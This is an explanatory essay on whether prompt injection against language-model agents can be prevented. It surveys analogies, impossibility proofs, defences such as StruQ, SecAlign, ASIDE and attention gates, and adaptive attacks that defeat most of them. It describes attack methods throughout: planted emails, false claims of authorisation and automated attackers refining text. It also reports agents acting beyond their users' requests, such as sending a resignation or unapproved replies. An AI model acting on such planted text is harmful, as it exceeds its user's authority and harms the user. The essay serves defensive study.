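David C argues that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. A SQL database executes instructions but stores data or uses it in queries, so a fix can enforce this existing distinction. A model only predicts the next token, so he sees no such distinction to enforce.

His account of databases is correct for queries the engine has already parsed. But a database that receives a query in one piece can't distinguish the characters the visitor typed from the rest. Engineers had to add a second input for the visitor's text, which worked because the engine never parses that input. The lack of a boundary in today's models therefore doesn't prove that one can't be built. But a second input isn't enough by itself, since one GPT-3 variant had separate inputs for instructions and text and still followed instructions in the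 text.

His account is right about what models output but leaves open how they produce it. Training can make the probabilities depend on where text came from. If the assistant in the training examples always ignores orders that follow a tool marker, the most likely next token after such an order will belong to a reply that ignores it. So a next-token predictor can learn to treat instructions and content differently, and some have partly done so. Gemma-4-31B, for example, followed an instruction far more often when it came in the system message.

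Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) also found signs of a learned difference, although they argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that perfect prevention is impossible. They ran 300 system prompts and 300 ordinary user messages through Llama 3.1 8B and measured the distance between the two groups of internal vectors. The distance rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. System prompts and user messages also differ in subject and style, so the model may have been responding to those differences rather than to the source of the text.

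A model that has learned to ignore orders in tool results may still follow one that is worded in a new way, whereas a parameterised query protects the database even when a visitor enters text that nobody has seen before. Evidence that models learn to distinguish instructions from content therefore doesn't contradict David C's stronger point, that current models don't enforce a boundary between them. He claims only a "good chance" that nobody will ever fix the problem properly, and his argument supports about that much confidence.

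### The compiler that overwrote the bills

David C would rather treat prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The idea of a confused deputy comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short article that tells a "nearly true story" about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record statistics on its own use, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the notes. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let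 the compiler overwrite the billing records.

The customer typed a file name where the compiler expected one, not a command disguised as data, so separating commands from content wouldn't have protected the billing information. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using when it opened a file.

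The obvious patches didn't work well. The compiler could have refused to write to any file in the system directory, but some customers might have had a legitimate reason to write there. A list of forbidden files would have needed updating whenever someone added a sensitive one. Tymshare gave the compiler a way to choose between its two authorities, but then found that some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

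Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer hands the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name. Customers have no capability for the billing file, so they can't hand one over. The compiler uses its own capability for the statistics and the customer's for the notes.

The assistant in the inbox example is in the same position as the compiler. It has the user's permission to read and send mail, and the stranger supplies a request and an address. The compiler comparison also covers the email announcing that invoices now go to a new address, which the SQL comparison doesn't explain well because the email contains no command.

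In Hardy's compiler, separate lines of code write the statistics and the notes, so a programmer can attach the right capability to each. In a language model, one calculation over the whole context produces every tool call, whether it serves the user's purposes or the stranger's, so nobody can attach the user's authority to only the part of the calculation that serves the user. This is a good reason to call models inherently confusable.

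David C therefore recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, mainly with ordinary software that restricts what the model can do. He likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it processes. The assistant would lose its send tool when it opened the stranger's email, and its calendar access when it opened the colleague's, unless the colleague had permission to change the user's calendar. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the rule's author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

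Capabilities made it harmless for Hardy's compiler to accept a suspicious file name, even though the compiler was no better at recognising one. Similarly, controls outside a language model could prevent some of the harm even if the model can still be confused.

### Are models fooled in the way people are?

OpenAI prefers to compare prompt injection to social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving away information or access. Its *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering aimed at conversational AI. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), by Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, makes the fullest case for this view.

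Shadwell and Spânu write that an attacker could once add an order to a Wikipedia article, and models would often follow it. As models became less vulnerable to bare orders, attackers began to surround the orders with a plausible story. They reproduce an email from 2025 that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and claimed that the assistant was already authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the email worked half the time with one particular user request. A filter that screens incoming text would have to recognise the claim as a lie, often without the necessary facts.

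OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and some of them will be believed. The employer's software limits how much the worker can pay out, so the worker doesn't have to be impossible to fool.

An earlier OpenAI post, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), made the same comparison, saying that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called this misleading because scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical fault in the model. It also argued that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, since companies can train staff to spot scams but only OpenAI can repair its models.

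One of OpenAI's own examples supports the objection. Its automated attacker found an email that made the Atlas browser agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. A human assistant would be unlikely to conclude from that email that the user wanted to resign. The restructuring email, by contrast, could easily fool a new employee. Attackers can exploit both weaknesses, and a model that resists the first kind of email may still be vulnerable to the second.

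The Decoder's point about training is less convincing, because developers can train models too, as OpenAI did when it retrained the Atlas agent on successful attacks. The Decoder's point about responsibility is stronger, because the Atlas post advises users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. The 2026 post puts more emphasis on limits that OpenAI builds into the product.

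Employers let people handle money every day even though people can be fooled, which weakens the demand that an assistant be impossible to fool before anyone uses it. But this doesn't make an assistant as safe as a person in the same job. A story that fools one employee may fail on the next, whereas an attacker can practice on the same model that thousands of companies use.

A prompt injection that works on one model may also work on others. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) refined deceptive emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tried the best ones, unchanged, on three other models. The emails succeeded 63.3 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4, 89.3 per cent on GPT-5.2 and 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but offers no measurements to support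 this.

Human victims also show the limits of separating instructions from content. A secretary who knows exactly who the boss is can still pay a forged invoice, and a model that correctly identified the author of every word in its context could make the same mistake.

### The inseparability theorem

Pant and colleagues claim to have proved that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models of the usual design. If they are right, the outcome that David C gave a "good chance" is certain for those models.

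A language model first looks up a vector for each token. The word "send" gets the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. System prompts and user messages also share much of their vocabulary. Using three tokenisers, Pant and colleagues found that 61.5 to 82.3 per cent of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in a collection of user messages.

Next they consider a detector that sees one internal vector and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

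```
error = ½ × (1 − TV)
```

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference, over all sets of vectors, between the two sources' probabilities of producing a vector in the set. It is 0 if the sources produce vectors in the same proportions and 1 if they never produce the same vector.

For example, suppose every vector falls into group A or group B. Trusted text produces a vector in A 90 per cent of the time, and untrusted text does so 20 per cent of the time. The distance is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − 0.7), or 15 per cent. The best detector labels vectors in A "trusted" and vectors in B "untrusted". It mislabels 10 per cent of the trusted vectors and 20 per cent of the untrusted ones, an average of 15 per cent. The error rate is zero only if the distance is 1, so any overlap makes a perfect detector impossible.

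Untrusted text also affects what the model does, because attention mixes it into the calculation that chooses the next tool call.

The last part of the argument concerns a property that Pant and colleagues call semantic-faithful control. Let s be the trusted instructions, and let u and u′ be two untrusted texts with the same meaning for the task. The property requires that

```
if u means the same as u′, then control(s + u) = control(s + u′)
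```

Here "control" covers the probabilities of decisions such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. If the model refuses a request in plain English, it must also refuse it when somebody writes it with look-alike letters, encodes it or adds a meaningless string to the end. The number of such variations is unlimited, so training can cover only some of them. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism that works only inside the shared calculation can guarantee this consistency.

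They exclude three designs from the theorem:

- Separate encoders process trusted and untrusted text through different networks, which exchange information only through a restricted connection.
- Typed attention blocks untrusted positions from contributing to the calculations that control the model's actions.
- An external policy engine, a program outside the model, decides whether to allow a tool call or a change to memory.

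They also exempt models that attach a permanent source label to every vector and count ASIDE's altered encoding as an early example. The proof doesn't apply to exempt designs, but they may still be insecure.

### Where the proof fails

Pant and colleagues first show, correctly, that good behaviour on a finite set of examples can't certify good behaviour on every variation. But in the main proof, they conclude that the property "fails" on an unseen variation because "the defense cannot guarantee" the same decision on it. That doesn't follow. A programmer who has tested a sorting program on a thousand lists hasn't proved that it sorts every list, but hasn't shown that it fails on any list either. The programmer might still prove the program correct by analysing its code, and an engineer might in principle learn something similar from a model's weights.

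The proof also assumes that trusted and untrusted text produce overlapping vectors inside the model. This is true of the initial token vectors, but attention then adds information about position, role markers and surrounding words, and Pant and colleagues don't prove that the overlap survives. They argue that a model with fully separated vectors couldn't process the user's text in the same space as its instructions. But a vector has thousands of values, so one could record the source while the rest recorded the meaning, and the model could use both.

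Their measurements don't establish the overlap. They used a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, which can be small even when two groups have no point in common, so a value of 0.76 can't show that the total variation distance is below 1.

One argument against relying on role markers is that an attacker can type them and produce the same vectors as the real ones. A correctly configured tokeniser prevents this, but imitations made of ordinary tokens can work almost as well.

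A larger problem is that semantic-faithful control isn't the same as security. A model could forward the invoice whenever a stranger asks, in any language or encoding. It would have the property, because it makes the same decision for every version of the request, but it would be insecure. Another model might refuse the request in plain English and ask the user about it when it is encoded. That model violates the property even though it never forwards the invoice. So even a valid proof that no model can have the property wouldn't show that prompt injection must sometimes succeed.

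Pant and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least this property, because without it attackers could change the agent's decisions by encoding the same request differently. They cite 2023 work by Zou and colleagues, who found meaningless strings that made safety-trained models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. This is good evidence that those particular models lacked the property, but it doesn't show that every model of the same design must lack it.

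Pant and colleagues found no such failure in their own behavioural test. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B a financial company's instructions and tried five known kinds of attack on each. Both models refused every time. The attacks changed the length and wording of the answers, but the researchers accept that this isn't a violation under their strict definition. These ten refusals are little evidence of how the models would respond to new kinds of attack.

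Without the faulty step, the argument still supports a narrower claim that developers should take seriously. If a model has learned from examples to resist prompt injection, no number of passed tests can guarantee that it will resist every attack.

### Rewriting dangerous prompts

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) examine a defence that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They prove that such a defence can't do all three of these at once: give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every result safe.

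Suppose each prompt has a risk score, and any score below 0.5 counts as safe. The defence leaves safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because similar prompts must get similar rewrites, it must also leave a prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that score doesn't count as safe.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning. This gives good reason to trust the logic, but Lean can't check whether the assumptions describe real software. Text isn't continuous, and many filters are designed to respond abruptly, for instance by rejecting a prompt outright. The main theorem doesn't cover such filters, training, changes to the model's design, checks on its output or human review.

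Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for separate, countable prompts, which shows that a completely safe defence of this kind must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same text. This is hardly a serious drawback, since a defence that replaced every attack with the same harmless sentence would do this too.

They acknowledge that the prompt on the boundary may do no harm if the model politely refuses it. A further theorem shows that clearly unsafe prompts can also get through, but it applies only when risk rises steeply enough near the boundary. In their data on GPT-5-Mini, no prompt scored above the threshold of 0.5, so none of the main theorems applied.

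### Claims that an agent can't check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument doesn't depend on how a model represents text. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. If the claim is true, the assistant should process the refund, and if it is false, it shouldn't. When everything the assistant can see is identical in both cases, it must act with the same probability p in both:

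```
P(acts on the false claim) + P(ignores the true claim) = p + (1 − p) = 1
```

An assistant that acts on 20 per cent of such emails will carry out 20 per cent of the frauds and block 80 per cent of the genuine refunds. Lowering one error rate raises the other by the same amount. A human clerk with the same information would face the same limit, and so would a model with separate networks for instructions and content.

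This proof is sound, but it applies only where two such indistinguishable cases exist. If the assistant can look up the approval in a system that the sender can't alter, the cases no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state this limit, and they expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision. That expectation is plausible but not part of the proof.

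They also tested how well such claims work. In 150 scenarios, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to read or summarise email, while a second copy of the same model wrote messages intended to make it send a reply. The attacking copy could revise its message up to 15 times in each of three runs. It succeeded in 96.7 per cent of scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for unrefined emails. Most often, it led the assistant to treat the reply as already authorised by the user.

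The set-up favoured the attacker, who could read the assistant's standing instructions. Those instructions also told the assistant to act without asking the user whenever sending seemed appropriate. The experiment therefore shows that the model was easy to persuade when it couldn't ask the user, although asking would have exposed the false permission.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal for advanced agents. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) makes a related criticism, that current defences look for instructions and so miss plain false statements. DataSentinel, for example, gives the model an instruction and raises an alarm if incoming text stops the model from following it, which a false statement may not do.

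False claims don't always work, however. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a test by Thornton in which comments in a program falsely stated that someone had already audited the code. The comments didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. Separation can't establish whether a statement is true, but it still helps against attacks like the resignation email, which depended on the agent mistaking a stranger's order for the user's.

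### What "can't be prevented" might mean

People who say that prompt injection can't be prevented may mean that nobody can guarantee every attack will fail, that every defence has some attack that beats it, or that no defence is worth having. These claims are different, because a defence without a guarantee might never be beaten, and one that an expert can beat may still stop most attacks.

Pant and colleagues' argument supports the first claim for resistance learned only from examples. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove something close to the second claim, but only for cases where an agent can't verify what it is told. In those cases, the agent can block every fraudulent request only by blocking every genuine one too. The second claim is a reasonable expectation for language models in general, but it hasn't been proved. None of these arguments supports the third claim, and their authors all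 recommend defences.

Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* states that most objective authorities think the only way to avoid prompt injection is to stop using language models, but it doesn't name any of these authorities. David C makes the narrower claim that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

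Some imperfect measures make a large difference. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave assistants 100 email threads, each containing a request the user had authorised and an unapproved request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34 per cent of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65 per cent. When the user added that they had to approve any message to an outsider, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12 per cent for GPT-5.2. No attacker was trying to get around the instruction, so the test shows only that a clear limit can prevent ordinary mistakes.

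Models have become better at resisting deliberate attacks, but no one has guaranteed that they will resist every one. The Decoder argued in 2025 that agents were hard to justify for banking because Claude Opus 4.5 fell for targeted attacks "more than three times out of ten", apparently when attackers had ten attempts. Attackers later succeeded against Claude Opus 5 only 2 per cent of the time, even with 15 attempts, though the tests may not be directly comparable. That rate could still be too high for an agent that can empty a bank account, but it may be low enough for one that can only draft replies for its user to check.

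## Can a model be trained or built to keep instructions and content apart?

Developers have tried to make prompt injection less likely to succeed by changing the model or how text is presented to it. The simplest methods mark which part of the prompt is content. Other methods train the model to give some sources priority over others or to expect content in a separate part of the input, and the newest change the model's internal calculations. The better methods stop most attacks written in advance, but very few have held up against attackers who could revise their text to get around the defence.

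### Marking content in the prompt

An application can put quotation marks or tags around the content and tell the model not to obey anything between them, much as Goodside suggested in 2022. This takes almost no work, because the model stays the same. But a stranger who guesses the closing tag can type it and then write as though the content had ended.

Microsoft's spotlighting, from 2024, makes the mark harder to imitate. In one version, the application puts a special character between the words of the content. The stranger's whole email then carries the mark, and there is no closing tag to copy. In another version, the application encodes the content, for example in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. The stranger's words then don't reach the model as ordinary English. The model has to decode the text before summarising it, and a weaker model may garble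 it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated tasks while reading planted text. The benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. The researchers say they put delimiters around the trusted text, whereas Microsoft's method marks the content. Their result may therefore not apply to the versions that mark every word or encode the text.

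The sentence that explains the mark is also just text in the context. The model applies the rule only because it generally follows instructions, and the stranger exploits the same tendency by putting instructions in the email.

### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow the rule. Their instruction hierarchy ranks system messages, user messages and tool output, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes the hierarchy as a more general form of its own method, which has only two ranks, instructions and data. OpenAI used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini and later trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to enforce one too.

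In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on InjecAgent, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent with tools reads planted instructions. None of the benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded. The researchers then trained a second model to rewrite the instructions, rewarding it when gpt-oss-20b followed them. The attacking model succeeded 95 per cent of the time on goals it hadn't been trained on.

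A rule about conflicts also doesn't cover requests that don't conflict in the ordinary sense. In the inbox example, the user asks for a summary and the stranger asks for an invoice, and an assistant can do both. The hierarchy protects the user only if the model has also learned that text from a tool has no authority unless the user grants it some. The hierarchy also gives the colleague's email and the stranger's the same rank, since both come from the same tool.

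### StruQ: a separate slot for data

StruQ follows the parameterised query more closely. The developer supplies the instruction and the data separately to a program, which joins them with reserved tokens as separators. The program deletes any copies of the separators from the data, repeating this until none remain, because deleting one copy can join the two halves of another.

The text in StruQ's data slot is like a bound parameter, the value that fills a gap in a database query. The program can guarantee that this text contains no reserved separator, but the model has to learn from examples what the slot means.

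Chen and colleagues made those examples from a standard training collection, in which each item has an instruction, usually some data, and a good answer. Of the items with data, they left about half unchanged. In about a quarter, they added another item's instruction to the end of the data. In the rest, they put a false answer and imitation separators before the added instruction, so that the original task seemed finished. The correct output was always the answer to the original instruction.

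They then tested two models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, on 208 tasks, using planted text that told the model to print a particular word. The best hand-written attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time on both models without StruQ, and none succeeded more than 2 per cent of the time with it. StruQ barely changed the quality of ordinary answers.

Automated attacks did much better. In one, a second language model wrote and revised the planted text. This attack succeeded 9 per cent of the time on the protected Llama and 36 per cent on the protected Mistral. Another attack used the target model's internal calculations to search for effective strings. It succeeded 58 per cent of the time on the same Llama model and 56 per cent on the same Mistral model.

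The instructions added in StruQ's training had nothing to do with the task. This didn't prepare the models well enough for the automated attacks, which fitted the planted text to each task.

### SecAlign: right and wrong answers

StruQ trains the model with examples of right answers but not wrong ones. When a classifier has only two possible labels, making one more likely makes the other less likely. But a language model has countless possible answers, so training can make the right one more likely and still leave the model fairly likely to answer a request that a stranger put in the content.

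Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore trained models on pairs of answers. Let x be a prompt that contains a planted instruction, y⁺ the answer to the real instruction and y⁻ the answer to the planted one. The two methods push the model in these directions:

```
StruQ:     raise  log p(y⁺ | x)
SecAlign:  raise  log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)
```

SecAlign compares this difference with its value before the new training, so the model learns to favour y⁺ more than it did then. Software can assemble the pairs, so nobody has to judge the answers by hand.

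The researchers trained five models on two simple kinds of attack, then tested them against both those and stronger attacks. Hand-written attacks never succeeded. In most cases, automated attacks succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, even though the attacker had full access to the model. An improved version became Meta SecAlign, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

### Putting the source into the vector

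With StruQ and SecAlign, a word still has the same starting vector whoever wrote it, and the model has to infer the source from the separators. Architectural methods build the source into the vector. Instructional segment embeddings, for example, add a learned vector for the role to every token's vector. If the vector for "send" is (3, 1) and the vector for the content role is (0.5, −0.5), the model receives (3.5, 0.5) when the word comes from an email.

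ASIDE turns the vector through a right angle instead:

```
"send" in an instruction:  (3, 1)
"send" in content:         (−1, 3)
```

The rotation turns each pair of values (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new vector has the same length as the old one and is perpendicular to it, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Real vectors have thousands of values, and the software rotates them two at a time. The application decides which tokens to rotate, so a stranger can't switch the rotation off, even by typing perfect copies of every separator. Developers then train the model further so that it can use the difference between rotated and unrotated tokens.

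*ASIDE* gives results for six models trained on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. Their separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of the same models trained with separators alone. Segment embeddings brought no consistent improvement. On one set of planted instructions, ASIDE cut the average attack success rate from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent.

Other attacks remained effective. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, 47.3 per cent of attacks succeeded against ASIDE, only slightly fewer than the 50.5 per cent with separators alone. This happened even though a classifier could distinguish ASIDE's instruction vectors from its content vectors in that model with 100 per cent accuracy, starting from the first layer.

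The researchers also gave planted requests the unrotated vectors that instructions normally have, without changing the rest of the prompt. The model obeyed them almost twice as often. This comes close to changing only the model's internal record of the source, so it indicates that the record affected the model's behaviour. Ordinary models have no such explicit record and must infer the source from labels and style, so the result may not apply to them.

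### Why a mark that nobody can forge isn't enough

Reliably marking the source of text makes it possible for a model to ignore a stranger's instructions, but doesn't guarantee that it will. A bound parameter never reaches the database's parser, but an ASIDE model has to process the rotated email through the same layers as the user's request, and use both in the same predictions, or it couldn't summarise the email. Training makes the model more likely to use rotated text only as information, but an unusual email can still make a call to the send tool the most likely continuation.

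To guarantee that instructions and content stay apart when a model summarizes an email, the email would have to influence the summary but not the model's choice of tool. The model produces both by predicting tokens from the same context, so marking the email as content can't by itself separate the two kinds of influence. CaMeL and similar systems try to separate them with software outside the model.

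### Learned attention gates

In October 2026 Shilov and colleagues published a more direct way to limit the influence of content. Their method gives each attention calculation in a layer, called a head, a set of gates. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the weight of text from each kind of source. The head then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Take the earlier example, in which the stranger's request had a weight of 0.5, the user's request 0.3 and everything else 0.2. Suppose the gate is 0.1 for untrusted text and 1 for the rest:

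```
stranger:         0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05    0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09
user:             0.3 × 1   = 0.30    0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55
everything else:  0.2 × 1   = 0.20    0.20 / 0.55 ≈ 0.36
```

If every gate for untrusted text were 0, the email couldn't affect the reply, so the assistant would be safe from it but unable to summarise it. The developers therefore used training to set the gates for each head separately. They used the same kind of paired answers as SecAlign but adjusted only the gates, which are 46,080 numbers in a model with 70 billion parameters.

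Most heads gave less weight to untrusted text, but a minority gave it more. Those heads seem to help the model notice planted instructions. When the researchers switched on only the gates for those heads, gpt-oss-20b reported 28.2 per cent of the planted instructions in a set of emails, compared with 11.0 per cent for the ordinary model. With all the gates on, gpt-oss-20b reported only 3.1 per cent. An assistant with this protection may therefore ignore the stranger's request without warning the user, which falls short of what OpenAI wants when a pasted article contains a suspicious postscript.

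### When attackers know the defence

If few attacks from a fixed list succeed against a defence, the list may just be poorly suited to that defence. Attackers can see how an attempt fails and change it. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues used attacks adapted in this way to get past eight defences, with success rates consistently above 50 per cent.

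Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then attacked 12 defences in this way. Their automated attacks generated texts, scored the defended system's responses and used the scores to improve the texts. Some used the model's internal calculations, some trained a second model to write the attacks, and others kept and altered the most successful texts. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

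The table covers five of the defences. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the content, and DataSentinel checks incoming text with a test instruction.

| Defence | Earlier result | Who obtained the earlier result | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Nasr and colleagues, with ready-made attacks | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Nasr and colleagues, with ready-made attacks | Above 95% |
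| StruQ | At most 2% for hand-written attacks, up to 58% for automated ones | Its developers | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | Its developers | 96% |
| DataSentinel | Almost no attacks missed | Its developers | Every case tested |

Four of the other defences were filters that try to recognise malicious text. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 per cent of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful attacks resembled ordinary office procedures. A filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked more harmless messages.

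MELON, another of the 12, runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the content probably caused it. Attackers who didn't know about this check succeeded 76 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 95 per cent when they knew how MELON worked, because they could write planted text that had a different effect during the check. The last two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers.

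These rates measure how often a determined attacker with plenty of computing power can find an attack that works, so they don't predict how often a typical malicious email would succeed. The researchers also warn against using them to rank the defences, because the tests differed. StruQ's developers had already said that it wasn't fully secure. But the results do show that Meta SecAlign's 2 per cent and spotlighting's 1 per cent don't measure resistance to an attacker who keeps trying.

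The original SecAlign had a similar problem. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked it with full access to the models. They used a method designed around how models distribute attention, and allowed slightly longer attack strings than SecAlign's developers had. Their attacks succeeded 75 per cent of the time on a protected Mistral model and 57 per cent on a protected Llama-3. Few attackers have that much access to a commercial service, but anyone can download an open model and develop attacks on it.

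### How the gates have done so far

The attention gates have also been tested against adaptive attacks, but only by their own developers. Shilov and colleagues trained several attacking models, each against a different target, and also tried each one on the other targets. The last column gives the success rate of whichever attacker did best.

| Target | Ready-made attacks | Best trained attacker |
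| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b with gates | 0% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 5% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with gates | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 36% |

The gates did far better than SecAlign in this test, and also better than GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model. But the attacker trained directly on gpt-oss-20b with gates rarely succeeded during training, so it had few successes to learn from. The 10 per cent came from an attacker trained on the SecAlign version. A better-trained attacker might find weaknesses that these missed.

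An attacker with full access to the model can get much further. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, improve an existing attack for use against the gates. The improved attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time on gpt-oss-20b with gates, using roughly three times as much computation as it needed against the model without them. On AgentDojo this meant about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per case, which a single modern AI chip can do in minutes, so the computation would be easily within reach of someone who can download the model.

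The gates also depend on the application to label the sources correctly. The developers accept that strict separation doesn't suit some tasks. For example, if a user wants the assistant to install software by following a web page, the page has to influence the assistant's actions. In tests without any attack, the gates reduced the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed on AgentDyn, another benchmark for agents, from 33.7 to 18.3 per cent, although the share rose slightly on AgentDojo.

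### What resisting instructions does to the content

StruQ and SecAlign train models to answer as if an instruction planted in the content weren't there. That works if the task is to judge an email's tone, but a model translating a recipe that ends with "Do not translate this note" would leave that line out when it should translate it.

*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs*, from June 2026, measures how often this happens. In one task, a model has to list the universities in a document that also contains a planted question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California". One that treats the question as part of the document includes Stanford in its list, and one that ignores it lists only the other universities.

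The benchmark has 1,168 such cases, in which models translate, edit, list or count. Its security score is the share of cases in which the model didn't answer the planted question, and its fidelity score is the share in which the model didn't leave out the planted text. The researchers tried 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting, and none did well on both scores. Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.5 per cent for fidelity but 47.8 per cent for security. With SecAlign, its security rose to 99.3 per cent but its fidelity fell to 71.0 per cent.

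The next table shows how four defences affected the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens to the prompt. The rows don't add up to 100 per cent, because a model can both obey the planted text and process it, and some outputs fit none of the columns.

| Defence | Obeyed the planted text | Left it out | Processed it as content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
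| Segment embeddings | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

With SecAlign, the model processed the planted text correctly more often than the unprotected model did, while DefensiveTokens made the model leave the text out more than half the time. A test that counts only obeyed instructions misses this difference and rates the two defenses almost equally. SecAlign was an overall improvement despite its lower fidelity score, because it correctly handled many of the cases in which the unprotected model obeyed the planted text.

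The fidelity score also overstates how well ASIDE works. It counts any output as faithful unless it leaves the text out, so even refusals and nonsense count. ASIDE left the text out in 24.7 per cent of cases, processed it in 39.6 per cent, and did neither in the remaining 35.7 per cent. Since the model obeyed the planted text in only 5.7 per cent of cases, at least 30 per cent of its outputs must have gone wrong in some other way.

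Llama 3.3 70B left out far more of the planted text when it used tools. Even without a defence, its fidelity was only 44.0 per cent in 252 simulated tasks. SecAlign raised security from 72.2 to 98.0 per cent but lowered fidelity to 31.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 reached 100 per cent security with 67.1 per cent fidelity, so a model can resist instructions in tool output without leaving out as much as the SecAlign model did.

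Training against planted instructions can also make a model ignore genuine ones. People often put a worked example in a prompt before the real question. When Shilov and colleagues did this with school maths problems, Meta SecAlign's accuracy was 2.0 per cent, against 93.7 per cent for the unprotected Llama model. SecAlign often answered the example instead of the question. In a longer conversation, it ignored text about chocolate chip cookies and wrote a recipe for Pad Thai, because an earlier question had been about Thai food. The attention gates barely reduced accuracy on the maths problems. The researchers think that SecAlign's short, one-question training examples taught it a misleading shortcut, which more varied examples might prevent.

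How much lost content is acceptable depends on the job. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* considers a system that must either keep a suspicious sentence or delete it. Let α be the probability that the sentence is malicious, C_sec the cost of keeping a malicious sentence and C_fid the cost of deleting a harmless one. Deleting is the better choice when

```
α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)
```

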